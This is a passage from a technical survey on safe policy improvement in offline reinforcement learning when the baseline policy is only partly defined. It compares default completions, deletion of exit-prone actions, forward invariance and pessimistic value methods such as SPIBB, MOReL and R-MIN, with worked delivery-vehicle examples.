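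With small logs, the estimated baseline did slightly worse than the true one on average and much worse at the 1st percentile. But SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimate than with the true baseline. At the 1st percentile, SPIBB with the estimate performed close to the estimated baseline for small logs and, from about 100 trajectories, close to SPIBB with the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB also did better with the estimate, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that estimation errors sometimes favor good actions, and that the algorithm tends to avoid states where the errors favor bad ones. The plain optimizer had a fairly high average but often returned policies far worse than the estimated baseline. Simão reports in his thesis that every algorithm reliably improved on the baseline in the easier setting, where the baseline was only one tenth of the way to the optimum.

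These results provide little evidence about uncovered states. On this scale, a policy that acted at random everywhere would score −9 in the harder setting, so an average only slightly below 0 means that the uniform default rarely mattered. Random actions also couldn't do much damage, because no reward was negative and they could only delay or prevent reaching the goal.

In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still used the same uniform formula in all their experiments, including one on a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. A small log can cover only a tiny fraction of these states, so the default determines most of the estimated baseline in that game. But the true baseline chose its action uniformly at random half the time in three of the four test problems, and 95% of the time in the fourth, so a uniform default was a reasonable guess. It is a poor guess for a hand-written controller,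 which usually picks a single action in each state.

The uniform default also depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Suppose the engineer listed five harmless variants of waiting at $u$ besides pushing. The default would then push one time in six instead of one time in two, and $w$ would rise from −500 to about −167. Always taking the short route would be worth 8.23, more than the baseline's 8.00. Listing more actions can also make the default worse. If returning to the covered states requires one particular action out of four, three times in a row, random choices succeed on the first attempt with probability 1/64.

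### Stopping or waiting

Researchers seem not to have tested a stop or wait default in safe policy improvement, so the points here are deductions. The main advantage of such a default is predictability. An engineer can think through a single action in advance, and a stopped vehicle is easy for a person to notice.

Whether a default of "do nothing" is harmless depends on the environment. In Wet Chicken, one of the test problems that Galesloot and colleagues used, a boat is on a river above a waterfall. The boat earns more the closer it gets to the edge, but going over brings a large negative reward. If it does nothing, an action called "drift", the current on the fast side of the river carries it more than two squares per step toward the waterfall. Even the "hold" action offsets only one square. Doing nothing by default would be among the worst choices in that river.

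If waiting leaves the state unchanged, an agent that waits by default will also wait forever and never return to the states the designer covered. With a reward of $-0.5$ per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the value of such a state is $-0.5/(1-0.95) = -10$. Waiting is more promising in the steel plant, where the decision is when to launch the next ladle, because the other ladles keep moving and may bring the plant back to a covered state. But each minute of waiting adds idle time and may break the casting sequence.

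A default written for one kind of exit may not suit another. Waiting works at the blocked position $u$ because the trip ends there without further loss. But if the vehicle took the untried road and reached $v$ in the middle of a rising river, waiting there could mean losing the vehicle.

### Copying similar states or imitating the log

For states described by numbers, such as positions and speeds, a default can use nearby data. The closest published method, again from Simão and colleagues, estimates the baseline from the distance-weighted pseudo-counts described earlier and ignores logged steps farther away than a set distance $d_0$. The estimated probability of an action is its share of the total pseudo-count. Suppose $d_0 = 1$ and only two logged steps lie within this distance, a wait at distance 0.2 and a push at distance 0.6. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the estimated probability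 of waiting is 2/3. If no logged step is close enough, the method gives every action the same probability.

They also trained a neural network to predict the logged action from the state. They used 80% of each log for training and kept the version that did best on the other 20%.

Their test used a simulated helicopter that has nine possible actions and starts in the bottom-left corner of a region. Flying too fast ends the run with a reward of −1. Leaving the region also ends the run, with a reward between −1 and 10 that is higher the closer the helicopter is to the top-right corner. For each method, the researchers generated 1,000 logs of 3,000 steps and 1,000 of 10,000 steps. The table shows average rewards, and its last two columns show the share of policies that beat the true baseline's average.

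| Policy | Baseline used | Average, 3,000 steps | Average, 10,000 steps | Better than baseline, 3,000 | Better than baseline, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True | 2.27 | 2.27 | – | – |
| No improvement | Network | 1.47 | 1.88 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| No improvement | Pseudo-count | 1.22 | 1.26 | 0% | 0% |
| SPIBB | True | 2.85 | 3.34 | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Network | 2.29 | 2.97 | 58.2% | 97.3% |
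| SPIBB | Pseudo-count | 2.23 | 2.75 | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 2.99 | 3.54 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Network | 2.48 | 3.30 | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-count | 2.66 | 3.45 | 78.5% | 98.0% |

Both estimates performed much worse than the policy they copied. More data helped the network but hardly helped the pseudo-count estimate, probably because averaging over neighbors blurs the baseline's choices no matter how many neighbors there are. With 10,000 steps, the improvement algorithms compensated for these errors. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did worse than the true baseline in more than 40% of runs. The alternatives that need no baseline did far worse on these small logs. Double-DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, averaged −0.77, and a method that reduces the reward of rarely seen actions averaged 0.37.

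The helicopter baseline covered every state. According to Simão's thesis, the researchers made it by stopping an ordinary learning algorithm early and converting its action values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. The true baseline therefore specified action probabilities in every state, and estimates of it could differ only in accuracy. With a hand-written rule, the designer may have left a state out precisely because it needs a different action from the nearest covered state.

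A neural network also makes uncovered states harder to detect. It produces action probabilities for any input, and the output may not show that the input is new, whereas software using a table of probabilities can report that a state has no entry. Testing the network on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because those data come from the same log and contain no uncovered states either.

An imitation network that ends in a softmax also gives a small probability to actions that the baseline never takes. SPIBB copies that probability whenever the action is too rare in the log, so the argument that a closed baseline keeps the new policy inside the covered states no longer holds. If the written rule is available, the software can keep these probabilities at zero in covered states by using the rule there and the network only elsewhere.

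Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) warn about such copies in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They want to train a policy without ever visiting unsafe states, so they need a behavior policy that stays within a safe set. They obtain it by training a network either to imitate a hand-crafted controller or to fit a log without unsafe states. They say that the policy fitted to the log does not strictly guarantee safety when run, because it may lead to states outside the log. In that case, they train only on logged steps and use the fitted policy to keep the learned policy close to the logged behavior, not to collect new data. For the imitated controller, they assume that its trajectories stay in the safe set, but acknowledge that ensuring this can be difficult.

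Imitated baselines do have a published guarantee. Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict logged actions and then use its internal description of the state as input to other algorithms. They prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the true baseline plus the estimated gain, minus an error in that gain and a loss $\epsilon_\beta$ due to imperfect imitation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

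$$\epsilon_\beta \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \pi_b(\cdot \mid s_i) - \hat\pi_b(\cdot \mid s_i)\rVert_2 + 2\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Rad}(\Phi) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged steps, $C$ is a constant, and $\mathrm{Rad}(\Phi)$ measures the flexibility of this kind of network by how well it can fit random noise. The sum measures the imitation error over states $s_i$ that all come from the log. With 10,000 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term alone contributes 0.43, even if the imitation is perfect on the log.

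This bound limits how much worse the copy performs than the baseline, and states the baseline seldom visits have little effect on that difference. It doesn't limit the copy's error in any particular unlogged state, where a new policy may spend much more time than the baseline does. Zang and colleagues also define the behavior policy as the share of each action in the distribution that generates the data. In a state outside that distribution, the share is zero divided by zero, so their baseline is formally only partly defined, although they don't discuss this.

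### When the default changes the computation

With plain frequencies, a default usually takes effect only after deployment. If the log contains no blockage, SPIBB assigns the short route a value of 10 under all four defaults, and the differences in the first table appear only once the vehicle is on the road.

An exception occurs when a recording ends just as the vehicle reaches $u$. The estimated model then contains a transition to $u$ but no action taken there. Software that is given the rewards in advance may compute the value of $u$ from the average reward of the default's actions, which is −500 for the uniform rule and 0 for waiting.

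Smoothed transition estimates make the default matter much more often. Smoothing gives a positive probability to transitions that are possible but have not occurred in the log. Galesloot and colleagues use it for the model behind their shield, though their SPIBB runs on plain frequencies. For an action with $m$ possible next states, their estimate is

$$\tilde T(s_i' \mid s,a) = \frac{k_i + \alpha - 1}{N(s,a) + m(\alpha - 1)}$$

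where $k_i$ is the number of times the $i$-th next state followed and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. This amounts to adding $\alpha - 1$ invented observations of every possible next state. They used values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 10.

Suppose an analyst ran SPIBB on such a model for the delivery vehicle, with ten short trips in the log and no blockage. The short route has two possible outcomes, so with $\alpha = 2$ the estimated probability of reaching $u$ is 1/12. Under the uniform default, the estimated value of "short" is

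$$\frac{11}{12} \times 10 + \frac{1}{12} \times (-500) = -32.5$$

and the algorithm keeps to the long route, which is worth 8. Under the waiting default the estimate is 9.17, and the algorithm switches to the short route. Both choices are right for the default in question, although −32.5 is far below the true value of 4.9.

The result also depends on the strength of the smoothing. With $\alpha = 5$, the estimated probability of a blockage is 4/18. Even under the waiting default, the estimated value of "short" is then only 7.8, so the algorithm misses a real improvement. The protection against a bad default weakens with more data. With $\alpha = 2$ and the uniform rule, the estimated value of "short" exceeds 8 after 254 short trips without a blockage, and there is about an 8% chance that the first 254 contain none.

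Galesloot and colleagues assume that they know which transitions are possible, so they assign the invented observations only to possible next states. Without this knowledge, the analyst would have to spread them over all states. With 50 states, $\alpha = 2$ and ten logged steps that all led to the same state, the other 49 states together would receive 82% of the probability, so the invented observations would outweigh the data. They would also affect the estimates for other states, since each state's value is used to estimate the value of every state that can lead to it.

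### Are defaults harmless if exits are rare?

The case for a default rule is that it is simple, needs no extra knowledge, and does no harm if the agent seldom leaves the states the baseline covers.

Filling in the missing actions with a uniform rule takes one line of code and lets an engineer run a published algorithm without asking the designer anything. If the baseline is closed and its probabilities are known, SPIBB on plain frequencies never reaches an uncovered state, so the choice of default doesn't matter.

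The claim that a default needs no extra knowledge is less convincing, because each default assumes something about the uncovered states and usually nobody has checked that assumption. Waiting is a good rule only if delay does little harm. Copying the action from a neighboring state assumes that nearby states call for similar actions, and choosing uniformly among actions assumes that harmful ones are few or mild.

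Whether exits are rare depends on the policy. In the delivery example, the exit-time bound is 0.1 for the baseline but 10 for the policy that always takes the short route. A log with no exits is evidence only about the baseline's exit rate.

The analyst has to check the new policy against the trips that resemble it. Ten short trips without a blockage are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a blockage rate of up to 26%. The analyst would need about 30,000 short trips without a blockage to show that no default could change the new policy's value by more than 0.1. Since the baseline takes the short route once in a hundred trips, the log would have to contain about three million trips. Only 30 short trips without a blockage would be enough if a blocked vehicle could lose at most 1 instead of 1,000.

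## Can the new policy be kept inside the covered states?

If we know which states each action can lead to, we can work out whether the agent can stay inside the covered states forever, and which actions allow this, without knowing any transition probabilities. But we have to rule out every action with even one possible outcome outside those states, and sometimes those are the only actions that could improve on the baseline.

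### Deleting the actions that can lead out

Let $\text{Next}(s,a)$ be the set of possible next states when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The procedure below follows from the definitions of covered states and exits. It solves the kind of planning problem that Schmalz and Jain study, with the uncovered states as the fail states.

1. Let $K$ be the set of covered states, with every action available in each of them.
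2. In each state of $K$, delete every action for which $\text{Next}(s,a)$ contains a state outside $K$.
3. Remove from $K$ every state that has no actions left, except final states, which need none.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. Look for the best policy that uses only the remaining actions.

The repetition is necessary because a covered state may have only actions that can lead to uncovered states. Suppose the delivery baseline has a rule for a side street $m$, but every road out of $m$ can lead to the uncovered state $v$. The first pass deletes all the actions in $m$ and then $m$ itself. The second pass deletes every action that can lead to $m$.

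The procedure ends because each pass except the last deletes something. When it ends, every remaining action leads only to states in $K$, and every state in $K$ is final or has a remaining action. An agent that starts in $K$ and uses only these actions therefore never leaves $K$.

The procedure also deletes no more than it must, because it keeps every state and action used by a policy that starts in some state and never leaves the covered states. Suppose instead that it deletes some of these, and consider the first one deleted. If it is an action, it can lead to an uncovered state, which the policy never reaches, or to a covered state that was deleted earlier. The policy can reach that covered state, so the action was not the first deletion. If it is a state, all its actions were deleted earlier, including the one the policy takes there, so the state was not the first deletion either.

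If the procedure removes the start state, no policy can rule out an exit, and the baseline is open. The user then has to accept some risk of exits or obtain rules for more states. To choose those states, the user can trace the record of deletions back from the start state to the uncovered states that caused its removal.

If the baseline is closed, the procedure keeps the start state and every action the baseline can take in the states it reaches. The baseline is then one of the candidates in step 5, so if the probabilities are known, the best candidate is at least as good as the baseline. As shown earlier, SPIBB returns a closed policy from a closed baseline without this procedure, so the deletions are more useful for methods that can choose unsupported actions, such as parametric SPIBB. The deletions are also less restrictive than a support constraint, because they leave in an action the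 baseline never takes if it leads only to states in $K$.

The list of possible transitions has to come from knowledge of the environment, because we can't prove from a log that a transition is impossible. An analyst who relied on ten short trips without a blockage would wrongly conclude that "short" always ends the trip, and would keep that action. Assuming that any action can lead anywhere is also a mistake, because we would then have to delete every action if even one state were uncovered.

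### What this costs in the delivery example

At the start, "short" can lead to the blocked position $u$ and "untried" leads to $v$. The first pass deletes both actions, leaving only "long". The resulting policy always takes the long route and is worth exactly 8.

The baseline is worth 8.019 if the vehicle waits at a blockage, so the new policy is slightly worse than the baseline. It meets the safety criterion with a tolerance of 0.02, but it gives up the 9.9 that the short route would bring. Avoiding every exit rules out any improvement unless $w$, the value at $u$, is below −190.

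An open baseline also makes step 5 harder with SPIBB. If "short" is a bootstrapped pair, SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probability of 0.01, but the deletions require a probability of zero. One could move the 0.01 to the remaining actions in proportion to their baseline probabilities. The new policy would then improve on this trimmed baseline, which is worth 8, but the published guarantee wouldn't directly apply because the original baseline generated the log.

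Trimming can even create new gaps. Suppose the baseline always takes the same action in some covered state, and that action can lead outside the covered states while another action there cannot. Trimming keeps the state but removes the baseline's only action there, and the log contains no data on the other action.

### Forward invariance

In control theory, a set of states is forward invariant under a policy if the system stays in the set once it is there. $K$ is forward invariant under any policy that uses only the remaining actions. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines two closely related regions for deterministic environments in which a constraint must hold at every step. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which it never violates the constraint, and the maximum feasible region is the set of states from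 which at least one policy never violates it.

If the constraint is "be in a covered state", the maximum feasible region is the set $K$ that remains after the deletions. A baseline is closed if its own feasible region contains the start state.

The algorithm of Yang and colleagues approaches the maximum region from within. It starts with the feasible region of some initial policy, then repeatedly evaluates the policy, identifies its feasible region, and updates the policy. The update maximizes the value inside the region and, outside it, tries to reduce a function that measures how soon a violation will occur. They prove that the region never shrinks and that it converges to the maximum. If we stop their algorithm early, the current policy is still safe throughout its current region, whereas if we stop the deletions early, $K$ may still contain traps.

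One of the functions they use to measure danger is

$$F^{\pi}(s) = \gamma^{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of steps until the first violation when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. If a violation means entering an uncovered state, this is the discount factor at the exit, which limited the influence of the missing actions in the exit-time bound. Reducing $F$ thus postpones the exit. At $\gamma = 0.95$, moving it from step 20 to step 60 lowers $F$ from 0.36 to 0.05. This would be a reasonable aim when the deletions remove the start state and some exit is unavoidable. In a random environment, however, one would have to minimize the expected value of $F$, and for that one needs the transition probabilities.

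### When the user accepts some exits

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that safety is a property of policies and can't be captured by a list of safe states or actions. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe with probability 0.8, while the other always ends in a state the agent can never leave. The shared state can't be labeled safe or unsafe, because the danger also depends on how often the agent visits it. For example, if a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing at each crossing, a vehicle has a 95% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 36% chance of surviving 20.

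Their argument applies when the user tolerates some risk. At zero tolerance, a list is enough, because a policy never exits if and only if it avoids the deleted actions. In the delivery example, a tolerance of one exit in 1,000 trips would allow "short" on up to 10% of trips.

| Exits allowed | Share of short trips | Value if the vehicle waits in $u$ | Value if it always pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
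| None | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips (as the baseline) | 1% | 8.019 | 7.919 |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 10% | 8.19 | 7.19 |
| No limit | 100% | 9.9 | −0.1 |

An intermediate limit allows a modest gain and caps the damage. But to calculate the permitted share of short trips, the analyst needs the probability of a blockage, and a typical log contains very little information about it.

Moldovan and Abbeel themselves limit the risk of being unable to return. They study an agent that explores an environment it doesn't fully know, and they suppose that someone recalls it at a random time $T$. A policy is safe at level $L$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

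$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \ge L$$

The average is taken over the agent's possible positions at the recall time and over all the environments it considers possible. The same return policy has to work in all of these environments. Suppose the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can't tell which. The trip is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists, because the agent doesn't know which direction to take.

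For a partly defined baseline, this requirement permits a visit to an uncovered state, which the deletions rule out, if the agent can get back. The return policy then acts as the completion in that state. The requirement forbids covered states with no way back, which the deletions would allow, such as a garage whose door locks behind the vehicle. A return policy that brings the agent back within a few steps would also limit the harm from a single mistake.

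The obstacle is again a lack of knowledge, since any belief about how to return from an uncovered state has to come from outside the log. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that an agent must be able to learn about a state before visiting it, which is possible only if the properties of different states are related.

Even deciding whether a policy exists that meets a given safety level is NP-hard. The method therefore replaces the uncertain environment with one that has average transition probabilities, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. This gives a lower bound on the probability of returning that a computer can optimize efficiently. In experiments that included a simulated exploration of Martian terrain, the method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

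The bound can be far below the true expected probability of return. Suppose the road back from $v$ either always leads home or always leads to a dead end, and both are equally likely. The true expected probability of return is 0.5. The penalty is the sum of the expected amounts by which each transition probability falls below its average. These are 0.25 for "home" and 0.25 for "dead end", so the bound is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

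### Changing the policy only in some states

The methods discussed so far restrict actions. Another approach restricts the states in which the policy may change and leaves the baseline in control everywhere else. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) characterize the best possible result of this approach in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*.

Let $X$ be the set of states in which the policy may change. In all other states, the new policy must copy the current policy $\pi$. Oren and colleagues prove that the best such policy is the solution of a smaller problem in which the agent makes decisions only in $X$. When an action leads out of $X$, the agent follows $\pi$ until it next returns, and the smaller problem treats the whole excursion as one long transition. The best value in each state of $X$ satisfies

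$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R_X(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in X}\sum_{k \ge 1} P_X(s',k \mid s,a)\,\gamma^{k}\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $R_X(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward until the return and $P_X(s',k \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the agent returns at $s'$ after $k$ steps. The construction resembles the options in SPIBB's proof, but here the old policy controls whole states rather than individual actions.

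In safe policy improvement, $X$ could be the set of states in which every action has enough observations, and $\pi$ would be the baseline. Both $R_X$ and $P_X$ depend on what $\pi$ does during an excursion, so they are undefined if the agent can reach a state outside $X$ for which $\pi$ has no action. Oren and colleagues define policies on all states, so this problem doesn't arise in their paper.

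Under their definitions, a partly defined baseline suffices if every uncovered state is in $X$ or unreachable. A state is unreachable if the agent can't get there by taking the available actions in $X$ and following the baseline elsewhere. If the baseline is closed and the start state is in $X$, we can keep the uncovered states unreachable by making only the baseline's supported actions available. For other baselines, the deletion procedure can do this if the start state survives and we also trim the baseline outside $X$. If we instead put the uncovered states in $X$, the optimization chooses the actions there, but it needs their transitions and rewards, which the log usually doesn't contain.

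A second result of Oren and colleagues requires less information. It uses a simpler problem that ends as soon as the agent leaves $X$, with a final payment equal to the value of the state it enters. If $V^{\text{sub}}$ is the best value in this problem and $\bar\pi$ is the resulting policy, then in every state of $X$

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; V^{\text{sub}}(s) \;\le\; V^{\bar\pi}(s) \;\le\; \text{the best value possible when only } X \text{ may change}$$

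The last three quantities are equal if an agent that leaves $X$ can never return.

The gap between the first two can be large. In an example from their appendix, one state offers three actions: end with a reward of 0, end with a reward of 10, or stay with a reward of 9. The current policy always takes the first, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If each action is rated by taking it once and then following the current policy, the second is worth 10 and the third 9, so a one-step improvement chooses the second and ends the run at once. Solving the restricted problem shows that staying forever is worth 90.

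In this simpler problem, an uncovered state on the boundary of $X$ needs only a value, not a rule for how to act there. Let $X$ contain just the start state of the delivery example. As before, "short" is better than "long" if $w$ is above −190. If an engineer knows that $w$ is at least −50, the short route is worth at least 9.4 and is the better choice, even though the vehicle has no written rule for handling a blockage.

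Both results apply to an environment whose transitions are known, and neither gives a confidence level for errors in a log. The paper's experiments test a separate contribution, an update rule for uncertain action values.

### Support constraints in larger problems

When states are images or continuous measurements, it is impossible to list every transition and delete actions one by one. Some methods instead try to keep the new policy close to one that already stays inside the covered states.

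Lim and colleagues collect data with a behavior policy that they assume stays within a safe set. They then learn action values from a target that favors this policy's actions. For a logged step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\exp\!\big(Q(s',a)/\lambda\big)$$

and the learned policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the behavior policy. The tilde stands for smoothing: $\tilde\pi_b$ mixes the behavior policy with a small share $\eta$ of uniformly random actions, because the derivation requires every probability to be positive.

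Lim and colleagues point out that the smoothing doesn't affect safety during data collection, because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. But the learned policy inherits the smoothing, so it gives every action a positive probability and can leave the safe set.

How often the learned policy takes untried actions can depend on the sign of the rewards. In the grid experiment, the values of untried actions stayed at zero. Suppose there are four actions and the behavior policy always chooses the same one, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Under the published formula, the learned policy takes one of the three untried actions about 0.05% of the time if the chosen action has a value of 0.5, but 92% of the time if rewards are costs and that value is −0.5. The untried actions look better in the second case because their value is still zero. The rewards in both test problems are never negative,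 so the experiments could not have shown this effect.

The grid problem was FrozenLake, which has 16 cells, some of them holes, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The hand-made behavior policy gave zero probability to every action that led into a hole and favored the best paths. Excluding those actions corresponds to the first pass of the deletion procedure. One pass is enough if moves always succeed and the agent can step back from every cell, but in other environments a trap might remain. The learned policy did better than the behavior policy, and training was faster and steadier than with ordinary Q-learning on the same data.

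In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. A run ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues counted any lean beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. They trained a network to imitate a standard feedback controller and compared their method with up to six others over five random seeds. Their method reached the best possible return in both versions with two discrete actions. When the force was continuous and the behavior policy came from a log, the method was too cautious and performed poorly.

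They also measured the share of runs in which the pole passed 9 degrees at least once. The method's share was lower than that of the other methods at most levels of return, and almost always the lowest at returns near 500. The lower rate is useful, but it doesn't show that the method prevents unsafe runs. The experiments also don't test gaps in the baseline, since a feedback controller computes an action for any angle and speed.

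Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each update may move the policy. Their agent keeps interacting with the environment, so the current policy takes the place of the baseline. In every state, the new policy must have the same support as the current one, and for each supported action

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \;\le\; C, \qquad 1 < C < 2$$

If an algorithm enforced this exactly, the equal supports alone would keep a closed policy closed through any number of updates. Like the cap of Sarafian and colleagues, the limit on the ratio only slows the changes.

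Delgrange and colleagues used batches of 1,024 steps in their experiments. If the delivery vehicle made 1,024 trips per update and the share of short trips grew as fast as $C = 1.05$ allows, the first blockage would be likely after about eight updates, when short trips still made up only 1.5% of the total. Without a rule for $u$, the vehicle would still have no defined action to take.

The purpose of the ratio limit is to keep a learned model of the environment reliable. Delgrange and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality by the average episode length times

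$$\frac{\ell_R/\gamma + K_V\,\ell_P}{1/D - \gamma}$$

Here $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the model's average errors in rewards and transitions under the current policy, $K_V$ is a constant that reflects how sharply values can differ between similar states, and $D$ is the largest ratio in the update. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the division multiplies the errors by 33 if $D = 1.02$ and by 420 if $D = 1.05$. Because the errors are averages, a serious error in a rarely visited state barely changes them. An error of 1,000 in the model's reward for $u$, which the delivery baseline reaches once in 10,000 trips, adds about 0.1 to the average.

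In practice, the method can't keep a policy inside the covered states, for two reasons. First, the proof that repeated updates converge to the best policy assumes a first policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Such a policy can reach every uncovered state that any policy can reach, so it stays inside the covered states only if no policy can leave them. Second, the practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't strictly enforce the limit, because doing so is much harder. Instead, it uses a penalty that removes the incentive to move further, much like PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

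The reported tests of DeepSPI don't measure whether the new policy stays inside the covered states. In a small maze, the agent enters one of two corridors at random. At the end, moving up brings a large reward in one corridor and a much larger penalty in the other. PPO's network represented the two end cells as the same state, so the agent always took the modest reward for moving right and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI represented them as different states and earned about 8. On 57 Atari games, with the previous action repeated 30% of the time to add randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO and a version of PPO that also learned a model but without DeepSPI's limit on updates. Delgrange and colleagues didn't measure visits to forbidden or unfamiliar states in these games. The policy network outputs an action for every image, so there are no uncovered states to avoid.

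## Can pessimistic estimates stand in for the missing baseline?

An algorithm can leave every action available but give low estimated values to actions with little data in the log, so that ordinary optimization avoids them. Scholl and colleagues classify many algorithms for safe policy improvement by whether they use uncertainty to restrict the set of policies, as SPIBB does, or to reduce action values. Reducing values looks attractive when the baseline has gaps, because the calculation needs counts and rewards from the log but no baseline probabilities.

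### Why a low estimate can replace a fallback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the principle in one line:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the ordinary estimate and $\Gamma$ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Programs that learn by trial instead raise uncertain values so that the agent collects the missing data. An offline agent can't collect data, and as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, raised values would only lead it to choose poorly supported actions with confidence. Lowering the values keeps it away from such actions, including good ones.

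A short argument shows how this can protect against doing worse than the baseline. Let $L(\pi)$ be a pessimistic estimate that, with high probability, is no higher than the true performance of any policy, and let $\pi'$ be the policy with the highest $L$. Then

$$\rho(\pi',M^{*}) \ge L(\pi') \ge L(\pi_b) = \rho(\pi_b,M^{*}) - \big[\rho(\pi_b,M^{*}) - L(\pi_b)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount by which the estimate undervalues the baseline. If the baseline is worth 8.0 and its pessimistic estimate is 7.8, the new policy is worth at least 7.8. The algorithm runs without computing $L(\pi_b)$, so it doesn't need the baseline's probabilities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that the same argument works for any comparison policy that the data cover well, whereas older guarantees required good data on all policies. The log usually covers the baseline well because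 the baseline produced it.

Kidambi and colleagues prove a result of this type for MOReL without assuming that the baseline is known. Their policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, but the guarantee requires a number of trajectories at least proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the smallest positive share of (discounted) time that the baseline spends on any state-action pair. The delivery baseline reaches the blocked position $u$ once in 10,000 trips, so $1/d^2$ is at least 100 million. A log of 100 million trips would contain about 10,000 blockages, enough to show what the baseline does at $u$.

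### Ways to lower the estimate

R-MIN is the simplest method. Scholl and colleagues obtained it by inverting R-MAX, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that gives rarely tried pairs the highest possible value. R-MIN gives them the lowest:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_k(s',a') & \text{if } N(s,a) > N_{\wedge}\\[4pt] R_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

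With rewards no lower than −1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, every rarely tried pair gets a value of −20.

A reward-adjusted model (RaMDP) applies a gradual penalty instead. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, subtract $\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a)$ from each reward, where $e(s,a)$ bounds the total error in the estimated transition probabilities. They prove that a policy's performance in the adjusted model never exceeds its true performance if the error bounds hold. Laroche and colleagues later replaced the penalty by one with an adjustable strength $\kappa$:

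$$\tilde R(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

For 50 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the original penalty for a state-action pair with 100 observations is about 17 per step. Scholl and colleagues tuned $\kappa$ for performance on problems of this size and arrived at 0.05, which makes the penalty for the same pair 0.005. The original penalty has a proof, but Petrik and colleagues themselves say it is extremely conservative. The tuned version has no proof.

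DUIPI, which Schneegass, Hans and Udluft introduced in 2010, estimates how uncertain each action value is. It computes a variance along with the value and carries it backward from state to state, so that uncertainty about a later state also counts against the actions that lead there. It then uses

$$Q_u(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \xi\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat Q(s,a)\big)}$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, $\xi = 2.33$ makes $Q_u$ a lower bound with 99% confidence. DUIPI ignores correlations between the errors of different pairs to save computing time.

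Liu and colleagues use a frequency filter. It keeps a pair's value if the pair makes up at least a share $b$ of the data and replaces the value by zero otherwise. An action's estimate is then

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\zeta(s',a')\,f(s',a')$$

where $f$ is the current value estimate and $\zeta$ is 1 for pairs that pass the filter and 0 for the others. The filter looks at how often the state and action occur together. Some earlier methods looked only at how often the action occurs within its state, and an action from the only visit to a state passes that test with a share of 100%. On a simulated hopping robot, one such method first learned a good policy and then lost it again. When Liu and colleagues also filtered out the 2% least typical states, the collapse did not occur.

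MOReL changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to HALT, the permanent bad state described earlier. In practice, it finds these pairs by training several models and checking where their predictions disagree too much, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Anyone relying on the theory should also check the code, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the published code does not include HALT and that its penalty differs significantly from the one in the MOReL paper.

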